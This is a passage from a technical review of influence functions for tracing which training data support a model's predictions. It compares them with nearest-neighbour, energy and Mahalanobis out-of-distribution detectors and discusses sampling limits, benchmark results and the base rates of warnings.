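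In this test, the other 261 facts count as lost because of the removed sentences, but some may have been lost for other reasons. The retrained model also got 158 facts right that the original model had got wrong. Interference between facts explains one of these gains, where removing sentences about Warsaw made Warsaw a weaker competitor to Prague in a question about the Czech Republic. Chance may also have played a part, because the two models saw their training data in different orders and the researchers trained only one of each. If interference and chance can turn 158 wrong answers into right ones, they could also account for some of the 261 losses.

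Larger models give similar results. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied TrackStar to models with up to eight billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding text that states a fact. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* points out that two definitions of relevance conflict in these benchmarks. A document can count as relevant because it states the fact or because training on it changes the model's answer. Influence is an estimate of the second kind of relevance, so a poor score for finding statements of the fact doesn't necessarily mean that the estimate is wrong.

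Yu and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity with their made-up facts, since only the documents they wrote could have been the model's source. They then added an equal number of distractors, which were documents in the same format as the test question but on irrelevant topics. TRAK's share of correct documents fell to nearly zero, and EK-FAC's also fell. Keyword search still did well because each fact had a unique made-up name.

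The gradients contained the information needed to find the right documents. With 50 documents per fact and distractors present, a plain product of gradients recovered only 1% of the correct documents. Scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, using the log-odds instead of the usual loss raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The top-ranked documents may therefore lack the answer because of how the method adds up the scores, even when the documents that contain it were among those scored.

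This also makes it risky to discard documents whose influence comes from very few tokens, as Grosse and colleagues did for their displayed lists. Their rule would keep a document whose influence came equally from three tokens, but an answer can be a single name of one or two tokens.

### Documents that help without containing the answer

For some questions, we shouldn't expect any document to contain the answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes, Bae and coauthors, 2024) compared factual questions with three kinds of simple mathematical problem, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and scoring documents containing 2.5 billion tokens of training text. The influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next. For the mathematical problems, a document often had a similar influence on different problems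 of the same kind, and the top documents often showed how to solve them with a formula or code.

Suppose a user asks for the slope of a line through two points that no training document mentions. Searching the training data for the answer would find nothing, but a page that explains how to calculate a slope would support the answer well. To judge coverage, a reader therefore has to decide first whether the model could have worked out the answer and, if so, look for documents that explain the method rather than ones that state the result.

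*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested whether models need documents of this kind to learn grammar. The researchers studied 15 grammatical patterns in five models with 67 million parameters. They ranked about 2.4 million training sentences by relative influence, filtered out those that contained the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points and a range of 3 to 44.

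The influential sentences were mostly related to the pattern by structure rather than vocabulary. One pattern concerned reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause, as in a sentence about patients "who can sell some couch". "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for this pattern even though it has no relative clause. The influential sentences scored a median of 4.7 times as high as random ones on a measure of how many parts of the pattern a sentence contained. Their word overlap with the test sentences was only about 15% to 33% higher than that of random sentences. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by keyword search also did less damage than removing the influential ones.

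Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3. The influential sentences were therefore not just useful for learning English in general.

For five patterns, the researchers had enough sentences containing the pattern to remove 60,000 of those instead. This did less damage than removing the influential sentences that lacked the pattern. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers chose the sentences with the pattern at random and the others by influence. It still shows that containing the answer is different from being needed for it. The filters may also have missed some sentences with the pattern, and the researchers didn't check a sample by hand.

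The size of the drop may be a measure of coverage. It tended to be larger for patterns that the original model had learned poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and the extra drop. The model was 82% accurate on the word "only", yet removing the influential sentences lowered its accuracy by 42 points more than removing random ones did. The researchers suggest that such a pattern is fragile despite its good score, as we would expect if a small part of the data supports it. But the measurement applies to a whole pattern rather than a single test point, and the study took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

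A related document may also match only the general form of the question. *Concept Influence* (2026) argues that ordinary influence depends too heavily on the syntax of the prompt. If a model gives flattering feedback on a poem and a user looks for the training data that caused the flattery, the top documents might just be about poems. The paper proposes replacing the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of a *concept vector*, a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as flattery. The user has to choose the trait in advance. The resulting list shows which data support the trait, but not whether they support this particular answer.

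### What it means when no document supports the answer

An influence ranking always has a top ten, even if none of those documents contains the answer or explains how to reach it. A reader who sees such a list may conclude that the training data have a gap. This conclusion is weak if the method scored only part of the data, which often happens because computing a gradient for every training document takes so much time.

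Suppose a corpus of a billion documents includes 20 that support an answer, and we score a random five million. Each supporting document has a 0.5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that we miss all 20 is

$$(1 - 0.005)^{20} \approx 0.90.$$

If we had initially thought the training data were equally likely to contain 20 supporting documents or none, finding none in the sample would raise the probability of a gap from 50% to only 52.5%. We would need to sample about 139 million documents to have a 95% chance of scoring at least one of the 20.

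Random sampling works much better for common facts. If 600 documents support a fact, a random sample of five million has about a 5% chance of missing them all. The method is therefore least reliable when few documents support an answer, which is when a person checking coverage most needs to distinguish it from an answer with no support.

Sindlinger and colleagues also scored five million sentences, out of 146 million in their first corpus and 196 million in Wikipedia. For grammar, they kept the original proportion of sentences with the pattern. But for each fact, they added all the removed sentences to the sample, because random sampling would have left out most of them. Their results for facts therefore show how well influence ranks supporting sentences that have already been found, and a user who samples at random would do worse.

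Grosse and colleagues tried to estimate how many sequences they needed to scan. They used a keyword filter to choose promising sequences, then calculated how many unfiltered ones they would have to score to find ten that were equally influential. For most queries they would have needed about five million, and they scanned at least ten million. This shows that a random scan can match a keyword filter, but both methods could still miss the most influential sequences in the corpus, and they acknowledge that they probably missed some.

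The distribution of influences suggests that some of the unscanned sequences could be much more influential. The highest influences roughly followed a power law, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. If the number of sequences above a given influence is inversely proportional to the square of that influence, scanning 200 times as many sequences would raise the typical highest value about 14-fold. Grosse and colleagues fitted distributions with even heavier tails for three of their queries, but we don't know whether the same pattern continues beyond the range they sampled.

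Scoring every document removes the sampling problem. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* did this for a corpus of 365 million passages (160 billion tokens). This was feasible because the paper's method, TrackStar, can store compressed gradients and reuse them for every query.

Even a complete search can rank the right documents too low. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues found the documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. As a rough guide, these figures suggest that a complete search would miss existing support 45% to 70% of the time. If the probability of a gap was 50% before the search, finding no support in the top 500 would raise it to between 59% and 69%. A supporting document could rank too low because it states the fact in the wrong order, because many other documents also state it, or because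 the model already predicts its words confidently.

A user can reduce the risk by searching the whole corpus for the names in the question and the answer, then adding the matching documents to the random sample before computing influence. The keyword search finds rare documents that sampling would miss, and the random sample can include relevant documents that use different words. If neither turns up a relevant document, a gap in the training data is more likely when the fact involves a distinctive name, such as the birthplace of an obscure composer. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence of a gap when the model could have worked out the answer, since the supporting documents may share no names with the question and may each contribute very little.

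## Comparison with simpler measures of distance from the training data

Keyword search sometimes matched influence at finding the right documents, with far less computation. Classifiers also have alternatives that take less computation, most of which need only one pass through the network per input. Influence is worth the extra computation only if it detects poor coverage better than these alternatives, or if its list of training examples is useful in itself.

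### How the cheaper measures work

A classifier computes a raw score, or *logit*, $z_k$ for each class and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The simplest warning sign is a low *maximum softmax probability*, the probability given to the most likely class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses it to detect errors and unfamiliar inputs, but cautions that this probability, on its own, is a misleading measure of confidence.

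The *energy score* combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_k \exp(z_k).$$

Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the energy retains information that the probabilities lose. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a familiar image and one from another dataset had top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Some classes get larger logits regardless of the evidence, which also affects the energy. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit. *CORE* (2026) notes that any score computed from logits alone will miss an unfamiliar input that produces confident logits.

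Other measures use the network's *features* $\phi(x)$, the numbers in its last internal layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the features within classes. Their score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

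$$M(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

Leverage in linear regression also depends on a Mahalanobis distance, but one measured from the centre of all the data. Suppose a single feature has 500 training values around −5 and 500 around 5, with a variance of 1 in each cluster. $M$ is 25 both at 0, midway between the clusters, and at 10. The leverage in a regression with an intercept is 0.001 at 0 and 0.005 at 10. $M$ is high at 0 because no training data lie there, while leverage is low because the two clusters together determine the height of the line at that point. The low leverage is reassuring only if the true relationship is close to a straight line.

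Nearest-neighbour methods don't assume that each class forms a single cluster. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales the features to length 1 and uses the distance to the $k$th nearest training example. This means comparing each input with stored examples, which, according to *ReMaD* (2026), can require a lot of computing resources for large datasets.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, discard the most isolated training examples of each class and then compute a *trust score*:

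$$\frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}.$$

A trust score below 1 means another class is closer to the input than the predicted one. The score identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did when there were few or moderately many features, but it had more difficulty with large numbers of features. It doesn't measure distance from the data as a whole, so an input 6 units from the nearest other class and 2 from the predicted class scores 3, as does one 600 and 200 units away.

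In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) search for neighbours in every layer of the network. For each possible label, they count the neighbours that have a different label, then find the share of held-out calibration examples with at least as many mismatches. The highest share for any label is the prediction's *credibility*. For example, suppose 60 of 300 neighbours (75 from each of four layers) have a different label from the predicted one. If 3% of calibration examples have 60 or more mismatches, the credibility is 3%.

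Papernot and McDaniel intend credibility to measure how well the training data support a prediction, so it is the closest alternative to influence as a measure of coverage. For distorted images and images from classes missing from the training data, credibility was below 10%, while the network's own confidence was between 20% and 50%. But credibility depends on the labels of an input's nearest neighbours, not their distance, so an input very far from the training data would have high credibility if those neighbours all shared a label.

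### Similarity in pixels and in the model

Koh and Liang's fish-and-dog comparison from the first section shows that influence depends on which images the model treats as similar. In the pixel-based classifier, a kernel support vector machine, influence depended on pixel distance, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while nearby dogs mostly harmed it. In the deep network, influence was much less closely related to pixel distance.

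Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of the deep network, which made it a logistic regression on fixed features. They compared influence with distance in pixels but not with distance in those features. A nearest-neighbour search on the features might also have found the other clownfish.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" examines what influence adds to plain similarity, using a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian in the formula, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. With the full formula, many training 7s turned out to harm the prediction. A list of nearest neighbours can't reveal this, because distance doesn't show whether a training image helps or harms.

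Koh and Liang also used influence to design changes to training images that would make the fish-and-dog network misclassify a chosen test image. For 335 of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly, they could flip the prediction by changing one of the 1,800 training images, too slightly for a person to notice, and retraining the top layer. The dependence on single training images that influence measured was therefore real, although the setting was convex, which suits the formula.

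### Results on out-of-distribution benchmarks

Keenan and colleagues compared their trusted-set method with the simpler measures on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution images. They used 1,000 held-out images as the trusted set. They tracked how far all the model's output probabilities moved during the random walk, rather than the loss on its answer. In the table of AUROCs, "near" images resemble the training classes more than "far" images do.

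| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted set, one input at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Trusted set, all inputs together | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
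| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

The version of influence that scores each input separately did worse than nearest neighbours in every column. The version that uses all the test inputs together did best on far images, but the simpler measures didn't use that information. Unfamiliar images may resemble one another, so a nearest-neighbour method that also compared test inputs might have improved too. This is therefore weak evidence for using influence to detect unfamiliar images.

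The ranking might also change with a different network. The Mahalanobis distance did worst in every column here, but in Lee and colleagues' own tests it beat the maximum softmax probability. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the maximum softmax probability. Two refinements raised the distance's AUROC to 0.99.

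In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured how much such results depend on the training method. They tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. The type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. Several detectors did best or nearly best on the network trained by the standard method, which suggests that their designers had tuned them to it. None of the 21 used influence functions, so we don't know whether influence is more stable. But a difference of 0.04 on one benchmark does not establish which of two detectors is better in general.

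Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether detectors of unfamiliar images were really just detecting errors.

| Detector | Wrong vs. correct answers on familiar images | Unfamiliar images vs. correctly classified ones | Unfamiliar images vs. misclassified ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

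The maximum softmax probability is good at finding errors, but it often does not distinguish difficult familiar images from unfamiliar ones. GRAM detects unfamiliar images well, although it is no better than chance at finding errors. A score's success at finding errors is therefore poor evidence that it measures coverage.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier learns only the features it needs to distinguish its training classes, and that no improvement in scoring can help if those features do not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54.

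Influence computed on the last layer alone would have the same problem, because that layer's gradients depend only on the features and the label. Gradients from earlier layers might still distinguish dogs from cats, but Keenan and colleagues' benchmark doesn't test this separately.

These benchmarks also test whether a method can detect inputs from a different source than the training data, which is different from testing coverage. A blurred photograph of a cat may come from a different source even though the training data firmly determine its label. In the earlier face experiment, a photograph of a woman with glasses came from the same collection as the training images, but those images didn't determine the prediction for it.

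### A fair test of a coverage score

A better test would change the coverage and check whether the score responds:

1. Choose a slice of the training data, such as women with glasses. Train several networks with the slice and several without it, using different random seeds.
2. Train more networks without a random set of examples of the same size, because losing any data may change the scores.
3. Find the test inputs whose predictions change more when the slice is missing than they do between seeds or when the random set is missing. These inputs depended on the slice.
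4. Compute each input's score with and without the slice. Measure how well the change in score separates the inputs that depended on the slice from the rest.
5. Test the cheaper measures on the same networks. Choose the damping, the number of neighbours and other settings beforehand, using different slices.

The table compares the variance score with the sum of squared influences for the three-axis example from the regression section, using a damping of 0.1.

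| Test input and examples removed | Variance score, before and after | Sum of squared influences, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First axis; half of its 100 examples | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| First axis; all 100 examples | 0.01 → 10 | 0.01 → 0 |
| Second axis; its only example | 0.91 → 10 | 0.83 → 0 |
| First axis; the example on the second axis | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.01 |

The variance score passes because it barely changes when plenty of support remains and rises sharply when none remains. The sum of squared influences fails because a loss of support can raise or lower it.

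When the slice is removed, a real network's prediction may change because the remaining data firmly support a different answer. A coverage score shouldn't signal a gap in that case. Disagreement among the networks trained without the slice would help identify predictions that the remaining data don't determine, although it could miss some, as in the gap in the earlier sine-curve example.

The usual test withholds a class from training and checks whether a detector flags it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 and tested on 6 to 9. Without a second network trained on all ten digits, we can't tell how much of this is due to the missing training data, because an 8 might get a high score even from a network trained on thousands of them. With ten slices and five seeds, however, the full test takes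 105 training runs: five on all the data, 50 that each leave out a slice and 50 that each leave out a random set.

### How many warnings are right

Even a detector that does well on such a test may give mostly false warnings if uncovered inputs are rare. Suppose that 1% of inputs are uncovered and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of covered inputs. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are uncovered and 9,900 are covered. The detector correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 990, so the share of its warnings that are right is

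$$\frac{90}{90+990} \approx 8\%.$$

This example is optimistic compared with the benchmark results above. If the scores of covered and uncovered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of uncovered inputs while flagging 10% of covered ones requires an AUROC of about 0.965. The nearest-neighbour AUROC for near images on CIFAR-10 was 0.906. At that level, catching 90% of uncovered inputs would mean flagging about 28% of covered ones, and only about 3% of the warnings would be right.

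A second detector can help only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose we apply one with the same error rates to the 1,080 flagged inputs, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It would keep 81 of the 90 correct warnings and 99 of the 990 false ones, so 45% of the remaining warnings would be correct.

Influence is a plausible second detector because it uses different information from distances between features, but Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured how much the two signals differ, and leave that to future work. They suggest using influence only on flagged inputs, which also saves time. Their method took 12 seconds per input on a small language model. At that rate, checking 1,080 flagged inputs would take 3.6 hours, compared with 33 hours for all 10,000.

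### When the named examples justify the cost

Like influence functions, a nearest-neighbour search returns training examples that a person can inspect. The paper on counterfactual distance describes an image of an 8 that its network classified as a 3. The nearest training 3s looked noticeably different from it, and some 2s were closer. A user who saw those images would have good reason to reject the prediction. If the user only needs to decide whether to accept a prediction, the nearest neighbours are probably enough.

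Influence is more useful for deciding how to change the training data, such as which records to correct or remove. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves training examples by similarity in the model's representation, and explicitly doesn't claim that those examples influenced the output. Someone who deletes the nearest neighbours of a wrong answer may delete examples that were making the right answer more likely. Influence estimates at least predict the direction of each example's effect, though the evidence in earlier sections is a reason to test that prediction by retraining before relying on it.

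A list of the most influential training examples adds little to a simpler distance measure if outliers fill the list, as they often do with ordinary influence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports the same problem, but it also found that the ten training images whose gradients were closest in direction to the test image's gradient did look like the test image.

For some language model tasks, comparing representations takes less computation than influence functions and may work almost as well. Schoenegger and Roth note that earlier studies successfully used similarity between representations instead of gradient-based methods to trace facts and find artifacts in the data. They suggest that this works because the methods often agree on which of two documents matters more, even though they rank the whole training set differently. That may be enough for choosing training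 data, but not for deciding whether a particular record caused a particular answer.

Reading the training examples also takes time. In the base-rate example, reading ten for each of the 1,080 warnings means reading 10,800. At half a minute each, that takes 90 hours and confirms at most 90 uncovered inputs, so each one takes at least an hour. A hospital might accept that for treatment decisions, but few people would accept it for film recommendations.
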